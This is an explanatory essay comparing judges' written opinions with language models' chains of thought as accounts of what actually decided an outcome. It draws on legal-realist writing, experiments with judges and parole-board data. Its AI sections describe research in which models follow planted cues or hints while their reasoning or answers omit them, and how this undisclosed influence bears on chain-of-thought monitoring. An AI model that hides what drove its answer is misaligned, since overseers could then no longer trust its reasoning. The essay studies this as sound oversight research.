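# Stated and actual grounds for decisions: judges and language models compared

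## Stated grounds, actual grounds and how a gap between them is measured

Judges publish opinions that give reasons for their decisions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also give reasons, and many write out reasoning before they answer. In both cases, the written reasons can leave out something that affected the result.

Hutcheson (1929), in *The Judgment Intuitive*, described one such decision from his years as a federal trial judge in Texas. In a patent dispute, one side called the device an invention of the highest order and the other called it a mere mechanical advance. He told the lawyers that he would read the briefs and the record and then wait for a hunch. The hunch came, he ruled for the patent, and he wrote an opinion supporting the ruling, though by his own account the legal argument in it had not decided the case. That argument pleased even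 the lawyer who had been impatient with talk of hunches, and both sides accepted the result.

The stated grounds of a decision are the reasons the decider gives, whether in a judge's opinion or in a model's reasoning or answer. The actual grounds are the factors that made a difference to the decision, which can be found by changing a factor and seeing whether the decision changes. In the patent case, the stated grounds were points of patent law. The actual grounds were whatever produced the judge's hunch, and he may not have known what that was. Some actual grounds are extralegal factors, meaning things that by law should not affect the decision, such as a defendant's likeability or the time of day. In research on language models, faithfulness is the degree to which stated grounds match actual grounds, though researchers measure it in different ways.

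People compare judges with models on this point partly because models have begun to do legal work. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, reports that the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven arbitration platform and that surveys suggest most federal judges use AI tools in some way. Another reason is the parity argument, the claim that the reasons machines give are no worse than the reasons humans give, because human reasons are rationalizations too.

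### The realists' charge

Hutcheson wrote at the time of the legal realists, American lawyers and scholars of the 1920s and 1930s who doubted that legal rules alone explain what courts decide. Formalism, the rival view, holds that a judge finds the rule and applies it to the facts to reach the result, and that the opinion records those steps. The realists charged that judges usually reach a result first and then write the opinion that supports it.

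Hutcheson wrote that a judge in a hard case reads everything and broods over it until a hunch arrives, the "jump-spark connection between question and decision". Only then does the judge search the legal categories for one that will support the result, because a judge "must at least appear reasonable". Hutcheson strictly separated the decision from the opinion, which he called an apologia. He limited this account to cases that turned on very fine differences of law or fact, and said he decided plain cases more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. He thought that after a hard case, judges sometimes can't recall how they reached the decision, so they couldn't report it even if they wanted to.

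Frank (1930), in *Law and the Modern Mind*, thought this was roughly true of all judges. He argued that people usually begin with a vague conclusion and then look for premises to support it, and that judges do the same. He quoted a letter in which Chancellor Kent, an American judge of a century earlier, described first mastering the facts, seeing "where justice lay", and then searching the authorities, where he almost always found principles to suit his view.

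Frank's best example is a drunk driver who runs someone over at reckless speed and is charged with assault with intent to kill. Courts in some states, such as Iowa, held that the charge requires an actual purpose to kill, while courts in others, such as Georgia, held that a reckless disregard for life amounts to intent. Their stated disagreement was about the meaning of intent. A scholar named Tulin found that the penalties also differed, with Georgia's statute on reckless driving allowing a far milder sentence than Iowa's. A Georgia court could punish the driver as severely as an Iowa court only by stretching the word "intent", and drivers ended up with much the same punishment in both states. Frank concluded that the courts had started from the sentence they wanted. The inference is plausible, but the states differ in other ways too, and nobody raised the penalty in Georgia to see whether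 its courts would change their reading.

It is arguable whether a court may properly consider the available penalty, but other items on Frank's list are plainly extralegal. He thought that a judge's small personal reactions to blonde women, bearded men, or a cough or twang that stirs up an old memory often mattered more than his politics or economic views. These reactions could affect what the judge heard, remembered or believed while he was still listening to a witness, long before he had any hunch. An opinion that then reasoned faultlessly from the facts would show no trace of them.

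Frank himself limited the charge, saying that a judge who cannot find acceptable premises for a conclusion will drop it unless he is "arbitrary or mad", and that legal rules both suggest hunches and check them. Scholars now tend to see him as an "extreme" realist at the edge of the movement, according to Charles Barzun of the University of Virginia School of Law. Judges have objected too. Richard Posner, then on a federal court of appeals, wrote that he and his colleagues decide most appeals in a modest, legalist way. But Posner (2013) added that features of the American system, including a constitution that is very hard to amend, push courts into interpretation so loose that it is hard to tell from making law. The two camps argued for decades, but Guthrie and Wistrich noted in *Blinking on the Bench* that researchers had offered hardly any hard evidence for either side.

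A judicial opinion written after the decision can still report the grounds for it accurately. A judge's hunch may come from long practice with statutes and precedents, and *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) treats intuition as a skill of this kind. A chess player who sees the right move at once may well explain it correctly afterwards. To establish a gap between stated and actual grounds, one has to change a factor that the opinion leaves out and find that the decision changes with it.

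### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Philosophers usually call the reasons that favour an action normative reasons, and the reasons for which somebody acts motivating reasons (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*, 2016). In a court case, these are the reasons that justify the result and the reasons that moved the judge.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the difference with a man called John, who suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. That motive explains what John did, but it does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

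Their legal example is a judge who must decide whether the phrase "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act covers wetlands. She can consider whether wetlands connect to rivers, whether boats have ever used them, and what the drafters intended. The strength of these arguments doesn't depend on whether she cares about wetlands. Suppose she does care and rules for that reason, but writes a persuasive opinion about rivers and the drafters' intent. Her opinion is a sound justification for the ruling but an inaccurate report of why she made it. Conversely, a judge who wrote that he ruled against a man because he disliked him would be reporting his reason accurately without justifying the ruling.

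Appeal courts deal almost entirely with justification. In American practice, as Babic and colleagues describe it, an appellate judge takes the trial judge's reasons as given and asks whether they are sound. Her suspicion that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police makes no legal difference, although evidence of a bribe would. Babic and colleagues think AI systems should be treated the same way. They argue that motives are mostly out of reach in both cases, and that a justification is what people subject to a decision can fairly demand.

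An adequate legal opinion does not rule out the influence of extralegal factors. Babic and colleagues accept that the law often permits more than one outcome. Where a statute allows a sentence of four years or six, a judge can write an adequate opinion for either, and the defendant's likeability can determine which one he gets. Each of those opinions would survive an appeal. The unfairness lies in the pattern across defendants, so finding it requires a test of the actual grounds rather than a reading of single opinions.

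### What an opinion, a chain of thought and an answer are for

Judges write opinions for the parties, for higher courts and for later judges who will look to them as precedent. Michael Kirby, who sat on the High Court of Australia, said that in cases of real ambiguity the judge's task is to offer the preferred result and give reasons why it should prevail over the alternatives. Leubsdorf, in *The Structure of Judicial Opinions*, calls an opinion "a condensed quarrel", a text that absorbs conflicts between the parties, between the judges themselves, and between justice in the single case and general rules. None of these purposes requires judges to explain how they came to hold their views. When several judges sign one opinion, they may not share a single account of how they reached it.

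A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. A model generates text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the reasoning can influence the answer. Developers train models to produce long chains of thought to improve their performance, mainly in mathematics, science and programming. Safety researchers became interested in this text because it seemed to show why the model answers as it does.

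The chain of thought comes before the answer, so the realists' complaint about the order of decisions and reasons does not carry over directly, but the worry about accuracy does. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes up Emmons and colleagues' distinction between a chain of thought that is part of the computation and one that is only a rationalization. Even when a model computes part of its answer in the chain of thought, it can leave out a factor that changed the answer.

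The final answer is the text meant for the user, often with a short explanation attached. Li and colleagues rank the available texts by their distance from the model's internal computation. The raw chain of thought is closest, the summary that some companies release in its place is next, and the explanation the user sees is furthest away. At each step, hedges and changes of mind can be lost, and the reasoning can come to look more coherent than it was. The user's version may also favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over accuracy.

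The result therefore depends heavily on which text is examined. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, counted keywords in the output of 12 models and found an acknowledgment of a planted hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. The final answer is more like a judicial opinion, because both are written for an audience, while the chain of thought is more like a judge's private notes. Comparing published opinions with chains of thought may therefore favor the model.

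### Influence, disclosure and hidden influence

A swayed decision is one that would have come out differently without the factor in question, or with that factor reversed. From it follow two rates, which are easy to confuse:

- The influence rate is the share of all decisions that a given factor sways.
- The disclosure rate is the share of swayed decisions whose stated grounds mention the factor that swayed them.

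Multiplying the influence rate by what the disclosure rate leaves over gives the share of all decisions that the factor sways in silence:

hidden influence = influence rate × (1 − disclosure rate)

Suppose several invented deciders each decide 100 cases. An extralegal factor sways decider A in 45 cases, and A never says so. The same factor sways decider B in 5 cases, and B says so a quarter of the time. A therefore has 45 hidden cases, while B has 3.75 on average, or 15 over 400 cases. Two more deciders, C and D, illustrate the point about the separate rates.

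| Invented decider | Swayed, per 100 cases | Disclosure rate | Hidden, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 0% | 45 |
| B | 5 | 25% | 3.75 |
| C | 45 | 100% | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0% | 5 |

Neither the influence rate nor the disclosure rate alone describes the gap between stated and actual grounds. A and C have the same influence rate, but C discloses every swayed decision and A discloses none. A and D both have a disclosure rate of zero, but A hides nine times as many swayed decisions. Hidden influence does describe the gap, but it doesn't measure how well somebody decides. C has a perfect score and still lets an improper factor settle 45 cases in 100, though C's candour lets the losing side see the fault and appeal.

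Researchers on language models use nearly the same quantity. They usually add text to the prompt to push the model toward one answer, such as a line reporting that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. This text is called a cue, or in some papers a "hint". Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, multiply the rate at which answers follow a cue by one minus the rate at which the chain of thought records a decision to follow it, and call the product unverbalized adoption. An answer that follows a cue was not necessarily influenced by it, since the model may agree with the cue anyway. To reduce that problem, the researchers keep a case only if the same model, given the same scenario without the cue, did not commit to a position.

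Other papers use similar words for a different fraction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses "hidden cue use" rate to mean the share of cue-following answers that fail to acknowledge the cue. This is one minus a disclosure rate, and it leaves out the influence rate. Decider A would score 100% on this measure and decider B 75%, so a twelvefold difference in hidden cases would look modest.

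Studies also differ in what they count as disclosure. If a chain of thought notes the professor's opinion once and then argues for the same option on chemical grounds, a keyword count would score it as disclosure. Young's main test, which checks whether the reasoning depends on the hint, might not. Gema and colleagues are stricter still and require a stated intention to tailor the answer. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model may also mention a cue that had no part in its answer, which is one reason to compute disclosure only over decisions that the cue swayed.

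None of these measures examines what happens inside the decider. Li and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for a stricter property, a match between the written reasoning and the computation inside the model, and they look for it by recording and altering the model's internal activity. Nobody can do that to a judge, so a comparison of judges and models has to rest on how the decision changes when the case changes. This test doesn't count factors that make a decider more confident without changing the result.

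### Paired and between-group designs

In a paired design, the same decider decides the same case with and without the factor. Language models suit this design well because each run can start with no memory of the last. In Young's procedure, which is typical, the model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it. The influence rate is the share of all hinted runs in which this happens. For each influenced answer, a language model acting as judge checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

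Models pick their words partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can differ by chance. Young sets the randomness to its minimum, as do Nguyen and colleagues. Gema and colleagues leave it on, run everything three times, and match each cued run to an uncued one with the same random starting number. Another safeguard is to run the unaltered version twice and measure how often the results differ. When Li and colleagues did this in one experiment, the two texts were identical, so they could attribute later changes to their own intervention.

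Comparing pairs also shows changes in both directions. Nguyen and colleagues altered the internal activity of models to make them acknowledge cues more often, and compared each chain of thought with the one produced without the alteration. Some began to mention the cue, and others stopped. The change in the overall rate is the number that began minus the number that stopped, divided by the number of pairs. In several settings both numbers were large and similar, so a researcher who saw only the overall rate would have concluded that little had happened.

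A judge who is shown the same case again with a more likeable defendant cannot decide it afresh, because she will remember the first version and probably guess what the experiment is about. Researchers therefore mostly use a between-group design, in which they randomly assign each judge to one version of the case. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their decisions differ by more than chance would produce, the factor that varied between the versions caused the difference.

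Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 judges read a file with a likeable defendant and 70 rule for him, while another 100 read the same file with an unlikeable defendant and 50 rule for him. The difference is 20 points, give or take about 13 for chance in groups of that size. If likeability never counts against a defendant, it swayed about 20 judges in 100. But some judges may try so hard to resist a defendant's charm that they rule against him because of it. Likeability could then have moved 50 judges in 100 towards the defendant and 30 against him, which would also produce a difference of 20 points. A between-group design therefore measures the net effect, which is only a minimum for the influence rate.

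A between-group experiment also doesn't identify which judges were swayed. Assuming for simplicity that likeability only ever helps, about 50 of the 70 judges who ruled for the likeable defendant would have done so anyway and about 20 would not, but the decisions don't show which 20. The disclosure rate is the share of swayed decisions whose opinions mention likeability. If none of the 70 opinions mentions it, the rate is zero. If ten do, the rate could be anywhere from zero, if all ten came from judges who would have ruled the same way regardless, to one half, if all ten came from swayed judges. With judges, then, a between-group experiment gives an exact disclosure rate only when no opinion mentions likeability, and otherwise gives a range.

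## Experiments with judges, and what their written reasons left out

Researchers have shown many times that extralegal factors influence judges. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) found that irrelevant numbers, such as a throw of dice, shifted the prison sentences that legal experts chose. This is an example of anchoring, in which a number, even an irrelevant one, pulls a later estimate towards it. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reported six experiments with judges, on subjects ranging from medical marijuana to credit card debt, and concluded that judges cannot put aside their feelings about the people in a case. But *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) points out that most experiments with judges use a short case summary and don't ask for reasons.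 Such experiments can measure influence, but they can't show a gap between stated and actual grounds because the judges gave no reasons.

Wistrich and colleagues collected many general statements that judges have made about sympathy. At her Senate confirmation hearing, Elena Kagan described judging as "law all the way down". Robert Satter, a Connecticut judge, wrote that he did not decide cases according to which party he liked more. William Brennan of the US Supreme Court, a rare exception, credited one of his most famous opinions to his empathy for people who might wrongly lose their welfare benefits. Checking a general denial against a particular ruling requires an experiment that records both the decision and the reasons for it.

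### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal and briefly explain their decision. The case closely followed a real one from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried war crimes committed there from 1991 onwards. The defendant was the most senior officer in the army of a country next to Bosnia. He had supplied an allied armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and training, and arranged salaries for many of its officers, although he knew the group was killing civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

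The two sides agreed on these facts. Their one legal dispute was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. The prosecution conceded that the defendant's help was not specifically directed at them, so he would go free if the law required it, and otherwise his conviction would stand.

Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* shows how the versions of the case differed. Some judges received the appeal of Ante Horvat, a Croat who later helped to lead a reconciliation commission and whose lawyers stressed his deep regret at the bloodshed. Others received the appeal of Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired a political party and told the trial court he regretted only that the war had not killed more of Serbia's enemies. These traits might properly affect a sentence, but they have no bearing on what aiding and abetting means. Nationality, later career and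 remorse changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The prosecution's brief against Vuković also had an extra paragraph urging the court to make a strong statement.

Each judge also received one of two precedents, which are earlier decisions that a court may have to follow. The Vasiljević decision favoured the defendant, because it defined aiding and abetting as help specifically directed at a crime. But it gave that definition in passing, while discussing a different form of liability. The Šainović decision rejected the requirement of specific direction outright, but it concerned an officer who had helped members of his own army and had been at the scene. A careful lawyer could therefore argue for or against following either decision.

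The letter inviting the judges described a study of legal reasoning and the role of legal materials, which gave them no reason to guard against being influenced by the defendant's character. Law professors who read a description of the experiment predicted that the precedent would have a stronger effect than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn found the opposite among their 32 judges, who upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. The precedent had no detectable effect.

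| Judges who upheld the conviction | Precedent for the defendant | Precedent against the defendant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Total | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

These counts come from the appendix's list of individual judges, except the seven out of seven, which follows from the sample size and the published 45-point difference. If the judges had followed precedent, they would have upheld more convictions when the precedent went against the defendant, but they upheld slightly fewer. With so few judges, the margins of error are wide. The difference between the defendants is 45 points, give or take about 29, and between the precedents it is 3 points, give or take about 34. An effect of precedent as large as 30 points could therefore have gone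 undetected.

### What the American judges wrote

The appendix reproduces the judges' reasons word for word. For each judge, the researchers coded whether the reasons mention the precedent and, if so, whether the judge followed it. They also marked decisions that contradict the reasons given for them.

According to Spamann and Klöhn, the judges' written reasons do not mention the defendant's characteristics. The one near exception is a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and dismissed his remorse, complaining that Horvat had not disciplined his officers or condemned the crimes at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". None of the ten judges recorded as reversing Horvat's conviction mentioned his remorse or his work for reconciliation, so if his likeability swayed any of them, they did not disclose it.

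It isn't clear why the judges didn't mention the defendant's likeability. Judges know they are not supposed to favour a likeable defendant, so some may have noticed the influence and left it out. Others may not have noticed it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the written reasons would look the same in both cases.

The judges discussed law and policy. Of the 14 who received the precedent favouring the defendant, nine mentioned it, and seven of those nine declined to follow it, usually because they read the key phrase as a remark in passing. Judges also disagreed about the precedent against the defendant. One who reversed Horvat's conviction thought there was enough disagreement to treat the question as open, while one who upheld Vuković's called the same precedent "persuasive and authoritative". Both positions are reasonable, and nothing in either judge's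 paragraph suggests that the defendant's character affected the decision.

In at least three cases, the judge's written reasons argue for upholding the conviction but the recorded decision is a reversal, apparently because the judge entered it wrongly. Two of these judges had Horvat's appeal and one had Vuković's. Two other judges are counted as reversing Horvat's conviction, although one wrote only that there wasn't enough time and the other wrote nothing. Correcting the three entries reduces the gap between the defendants from 45 points to 40, and leaving out the two judges who gave no reasons for reversing reduces it to 33. If the defendant made no difference, a gap of at least 33 points would still arise by chance about 8% of the time in a sample this small.

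### Whether the effect of the defendant held up

Spamann and colleagues then ran the experiment in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India, and pooled the results with the American ones, for a total of 299 judges. Outside the United States they added a third precedent, which strongly favoured the defendant. They also asked the judges to choose a prison sentence, and explained the task with an example that served as an anchor by mentioning 10, 25 or 40 years.

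| What varied | Estimated effect | Probability of a result this extreme by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | 9 points more convictions upheld for Vuković | 0.06 |
| Precedent against the defendant, compared with one weakly for him | 5 points more convictions upheld | 0.19 |
| Precedent against the defendant, compared with one strongly for him | 6 points more convictions upheld | 0.16 |
| Number of years in the example | Longer sentences with higher numbers (rank correlation 0.16) | below 0.01 |

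The effect of the defendant was therefore about a fifth of what it had been among the American judges. A probability of 0.06 corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly zero to 18 points. The sample includes the earlier American judges, so it is not an independent check. Weighted by the number of judges, a 45-point difference among the 29 Americans and the 23-point difference that the researchers found in China would alone produce about eight of the nine points. That leaves very little for the other five countries. Most judges upheld the conviction whichever defendant they had, which may have limited how much sympathy could affect the results.

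In a separate test, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The plan of analysis was registered in advance, and the study found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions. A traffic accident stirs weaker feelings than a war crime, so sympathy may matter in war crimes cases and not in accident cases. But small experiments with striking results tend to overestimate effects, and the 45 points was probably an overestimate. In the war crimes case, the effect of the defendant has kept its direction but is much smaller and less certain.

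The comparison with precedent is also imprecise. Spamann and colleagues compare the odds of upholding a conviction, meaning the number of judges who uphold it divided by the number who reverse it. They estimate that the odds under the precedent against the defendant were between 0.7 and 4.0 times the odds under the one strongly for him. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, while a ratio of 4 would mean a large one, equivalent to raising the share of convictions upheld from 60% to about 86%. They also estimate that the odds ratio for precedent was between 0.3 and 2.6 times the odds ratio for the defendant. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021), the published version of the study, calls the effect of precedent "barely detectable" and, at most, not much greater than the effects of the irrelevant factors. The data are consistent with that description, but also with an effect of precedent more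 than twice as strong as the defendant's.

Of the 299 judges, 290 gave written reasons, averaging 172 words. American judges averaged about 94 words and French judges about 262. Four people coded the texts, and the researchers compared how often judges in each country argued from the statute, from policy and from precedent. American and Indian judges were at opposite extremes in how often they mentioned precedent, although both countries have a tradition of binding case law. Mentioning the precedent was at best a weak sign that it had mattered. Among judges who mentioned it, the share of convictions upheld differed between precedents by 10 or 11 percentage points. This was about twice the difference in the full sample, but even that could be due to chance.

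Precedent had a weak effect, but bias didn't necessarily decide the rest. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review of this research, describes the effect of law in direct experiments as "puzzlingly weak", but adds that unexplained differences between judges could come from either legal or nonlegal factors. Two judges may read the same statute differently for reasons that have nothing to do with the parties. The review also argues that we can plausibly learn about real courts only from fairly realistic experiments with real judges, which is a point in favour of the war crimes experiment. Researchers have since given the same appeal to law students and language models, with different results.

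### A precedent that Chinese judges could not cite

An opinion can also leave out an actual ground because a rule forbids judges to cite it. China's Supreme People's Court bars courts at every level from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for a small set of Guiding Cases that it selects and edits itself. There were 92 of these by the end of 2017. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, attribute the ban to a fear that case law would give judges too much power and independence from the Communist Party. The ban's wording may allow mentioning a case without relying on it, but they know of no Chinese court that does so.

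In a 2004 survey of 130 judges in Guangdong province, China, about 62% also said that earlier cases had barely any influence on their decisions or none. Yet Chinese courts have put tens of millions of legal documents online, and lawyers there advise one another on how to find helpful cases and give them to the judge.

Liu and colleagues gave the war crimes appeal to 48 judges in Zhejiang province in 2016. Ten of them received the precedent that strongly favoured the defendant. This was the tribunal's actual ruling in the case the experiment was based on, with the names and some details changed, so following it meant reversing the conviction. Six of the ten (60%) reversed, compared with 3 of the 21 (14%) who received the precedent against the defendant and 3 of the 17 (18%) who received the one that weakly favoured him. If the precedents made no difference, results this uneven would occur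 about 2% of the time.

Only 14 of the 48 judges, or 29%, mentioned the precedent in their reasons. Eight of them followed it and six expressly refused to. The other 34 did not mention it, yet the effect among them was about as strong as in the full sample. The judges also seem to have paid attention to the precedent. The computer logged an average of 2.9 minutes reading it and 0.8 minutes reading the statute, and about two thirds of the judges opened the precedent first. The precedents were much longer than the statute, but nobody had time to read either text in full, so the reading times reflect what the judges chose to look at.

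Liu and colleagues contrast these judges with the 32 Americans, who often cited the precedent and claimed to follow it but showed no sign of its influence. A reader relying on the written reasons would therefore miss something that appears to have mattered to the Chinese judges, and would credit the precedent with an influence on the Americans that it may not have had.

The Chinese judges' failure to mention precedent is not good evidence of concealment. As imaginary members of an international tribunal, they were free to cite its decisions, but they were used to writing opinions that, by convention, don't cite cases. A Chinese lawyer who knows the convention would not take silence about precedent to mean that it played no part. A judge persuaded by the earlier ruling could also repeat its arguments as her own, and her written reasons would then accurately give the argument that persuaded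 her and omit only its source. A judge swayed by a likeable defendant can't do the same, because she can't restate his charm as a point of law. A low disclosure rate for precedent is therefore a different kind of failure from a low rate for likeability, and a much less serious one.

The result rests on the ten judges who received the strong precedent. Five of the six who had Horvat's appeal reversed his conviction, but only one of the four who had Vuković's did so. That pattern would fit judges who use a helpful precedent when they like the defendant, but with ten judges it could easily be chance. The effect did not appear in India, where every judge who received the strongly favourable precedent upheld the conviction.

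### How a legal argument can absorb an influence

When a factor that judges may not mention affects a decision, they must still justify that decision in the opinion. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) reported experiments with serving Chinese judges. They first confirmed that extralegal factors can influence decisions, and then examined how the judges justified the results. The judges stretched or narrowed legal standards and concepts, and adjusted whether a law applied to the case. They also found or denied that one event had caused another or that it was foreseeable, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

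Some of the American judges' reasons in the war crimes appeal were of this kind. The parties had limited the appeal to the question of specific direction, and nobody disputed that the defendant's help had contributed substantially to the crimes. One judge accepted that the precedent had rejected the requirement of specific direction, which should have settled the matter against Horvat, but reversed the conviction anyway on the ground that the agreed facts did not show a substantial enough contribution. Another reversed it on the ground that there was no conclusive proof that Horvat had wilfully targeted civilians, although that was not the question on appeal either.

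Similar reasoning could also work against a defendant. One judge who had Vuković's appeal held that aiding and abetting requires specific direction. Vuković should then have gone free, because the prosecution had conceded that the facts did not show specific direction. The judge upheld the conviction anyway, reasoning that any support Vuković gave after learning of the sniping could count as intended to further the crime.

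These three judges had under an hour to deal with unfamiliar law, and some of their reasoning may simply be mistaken, so we can't conclude that the defendant's character swayed them. The examples do show how much latitude a single legal question leaves judges. Based on their own experiments, Liu and Li doubt that requiring a reasoned opinion guarantees transparency.

Their finding also complicates the idea that judges reach a conclusion and then add reasons for show. If sympathy affects how a judge understands causation or foreseeability, she may sincerely believe the argument she writes down. Her opinion would then correctly report the last step of her reasoning but omit the sympathy that influenced it. Frank made much the same point about judges' reactions to witnesses.

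### Whether writing reasons changes the decision

Giving reasons for a decision may also change the decision. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) explain that people expect this because writing forces a judge to think more slowly, and because a judge who has to answer for her reasons has more cause to stick to the law. Many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons, or none at all. Katz and Zamir designed four pre-registered experiments to test whether giving reasons affects the willingness to depart from a legal rule. The experiments used hard cases, in which the rule leads to one result and fairness seems to call for another.

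Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, had already given Chinese judges a similar case. A poor man was taking his wife, whose waters had broken, to hospital by motorcycle when he hit another man. The victim spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the driver could easily pay. The law required the driver to pay it, but sympathy for him was a reason to reduce the amount. Some judges gave their verdict before explaining it, while others had to write their reasons first. Those who wrote their reasons first were more inclined to apply the law as it stood.

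This was one of four experiments, with 184 judges in all, on whether formality makes judges more cautious. Judges also decided less impulsively when they read the arguments in formal legal language, and when they first had to define a difficult legal term unrelated to the case. In the remaining experiment, Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions anonymously, which made no detectable difference. The contrast suggests that writing reasons may help because of the thinking it requires, whether or not anybody reads them. But an anonymous discussion among students puts much less pressure on a judge than expecting a higher court to review a signed opinion, and Liu accepts that the test may have been too weak.

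The most direct evidence on bias comes from Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* Liu gave some Chinese judges material meant to make them dislike a defendant. The material had significantly less effect on the decisions of judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding. In a second experiment, a compulsory period of deliberation reduced the bias similarly, so much of the reduction may come from slowing judges down rather than from writing reasons.

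Reasons can therefore be part of how a judge reaches a decision, which goes against the harsher versions of the realists' charge, but they have to be written first. In the Chinese version of the war crimes experiment, the judges ticked a box to uphold or reverse the conviction and typed their reasons underneath. They knew from the start that they would have to explain themselves, but nothing made them write the explanation before choosing. If they had, the defendant's character might have had less effect. A language model's chain of thought also comes before its answer, so the model is more like Liu's reasons-first judges than like judges who write an opinion after making up their minds.

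Writing reasons before deciding could lower the influence rate without raising the disclosure rate. A court that required this might make fairer decisions, but its judges might be no more candid in their opinions about the bias that remained.

Liu also tested what happens when judges have somebody else write their reasons, as American judges often do with law clerks, and found that delegation reinforced the bias. A judge who has to write her own reasons may find that the argument for her preferred result doesn't work and change her mind, but she may never discover the problem if a clerk writes them for her.

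## Court records and the dispute over the meal-break parole study

The judges in the war crimes experiment knew that nobody would go to prison because of their answers. Court records contain real rulings, but a researcher who works from them can't choose which prisoners see a rested judge and which see a tired one. She has to find something that already varies effectively at random, such as a prisoner's place in the day's queue, and her conclusion is only as reliable as the claim that it varies that way.

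*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the most famous study of this kind, tested the common caricature of legal realism that justice is what the judge ate for breakfast. It examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards and found that prisoners were far more likely to get a favorable ruling just after the judge had eaten.

### Eight judges and three sessions a day

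Eight judges, with more than 22 years' experience on average, made the rulings on 50 days over ten months. Their two boards served four major prisons and handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advised each judge. About 78% of the rulings concerned parole, and the rest concerned other requests, such as a transfer to another prison or the removal of a tracking device.

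A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session, and the share fell steadily to nearly zero by the end.

Prisoners with similar records showed the same pattern. Among men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier imprisonment, 52% to 63% succeeded in the first three cases of a session, depending on time served, compared with 9% to 27% in the last three. The pattern also remained when Danziger and colleagues controlled for the gravity of the crime, time served, earlier imprisonments, sex and ethnicity.

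Danziger and colleagues suspected that the judges were mentally depleted. In this theory, making decisions uses up a limited mental resource, which rest or food can restore. Refusing a request leaves the prisoner where he is, so a depleted judge might fall back on refusal as the easier choice. Refusals did take less time, at 5.2 minutes on average against 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were shorter, at 47 words against 90. But the researchers did not measure the judges' mental state. Every break involved both food and rest, so they could not say which mattered.

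The finding became well known. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who had edited the paper for its journal, presented the finding in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* as bad news about tired and hungry judges. The paper, by Danziger and colleagues, has 1,012 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications.

### Whether the order of cases was random

If weaker cases tended to come later in a session, success rates would fall even if the judges never tired. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order of cases depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and had nothing to do with the merits. The lawyers could not see the hearings from their waiting room, so they did not know how many cases had gone before or when the judge had last eaten. The judge chose when to take a break, but learned the details of a case only when a clerk presented it.

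Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* reported doubts about the study from Jeffrey Rachlinski, who has run many experiments on judges. He thought the result too neat to be plausible and suspected that the judges had chosen the order of their cases without the researchers realising. Jonathan Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary. But if the order depended on when lawyers arrived, it is unclear where prisoners without lawyers were placed.

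In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) examined data from the original study and another 227 decisions from 12 hearing days. They also interviewed three lawyers, a parole judge and five officials of the prison service and court management. They learned that a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break and to start on another afterwards. Within each session, prisoners without lawyers usually went last. These prisoners made up about a third of the cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with lawyers.

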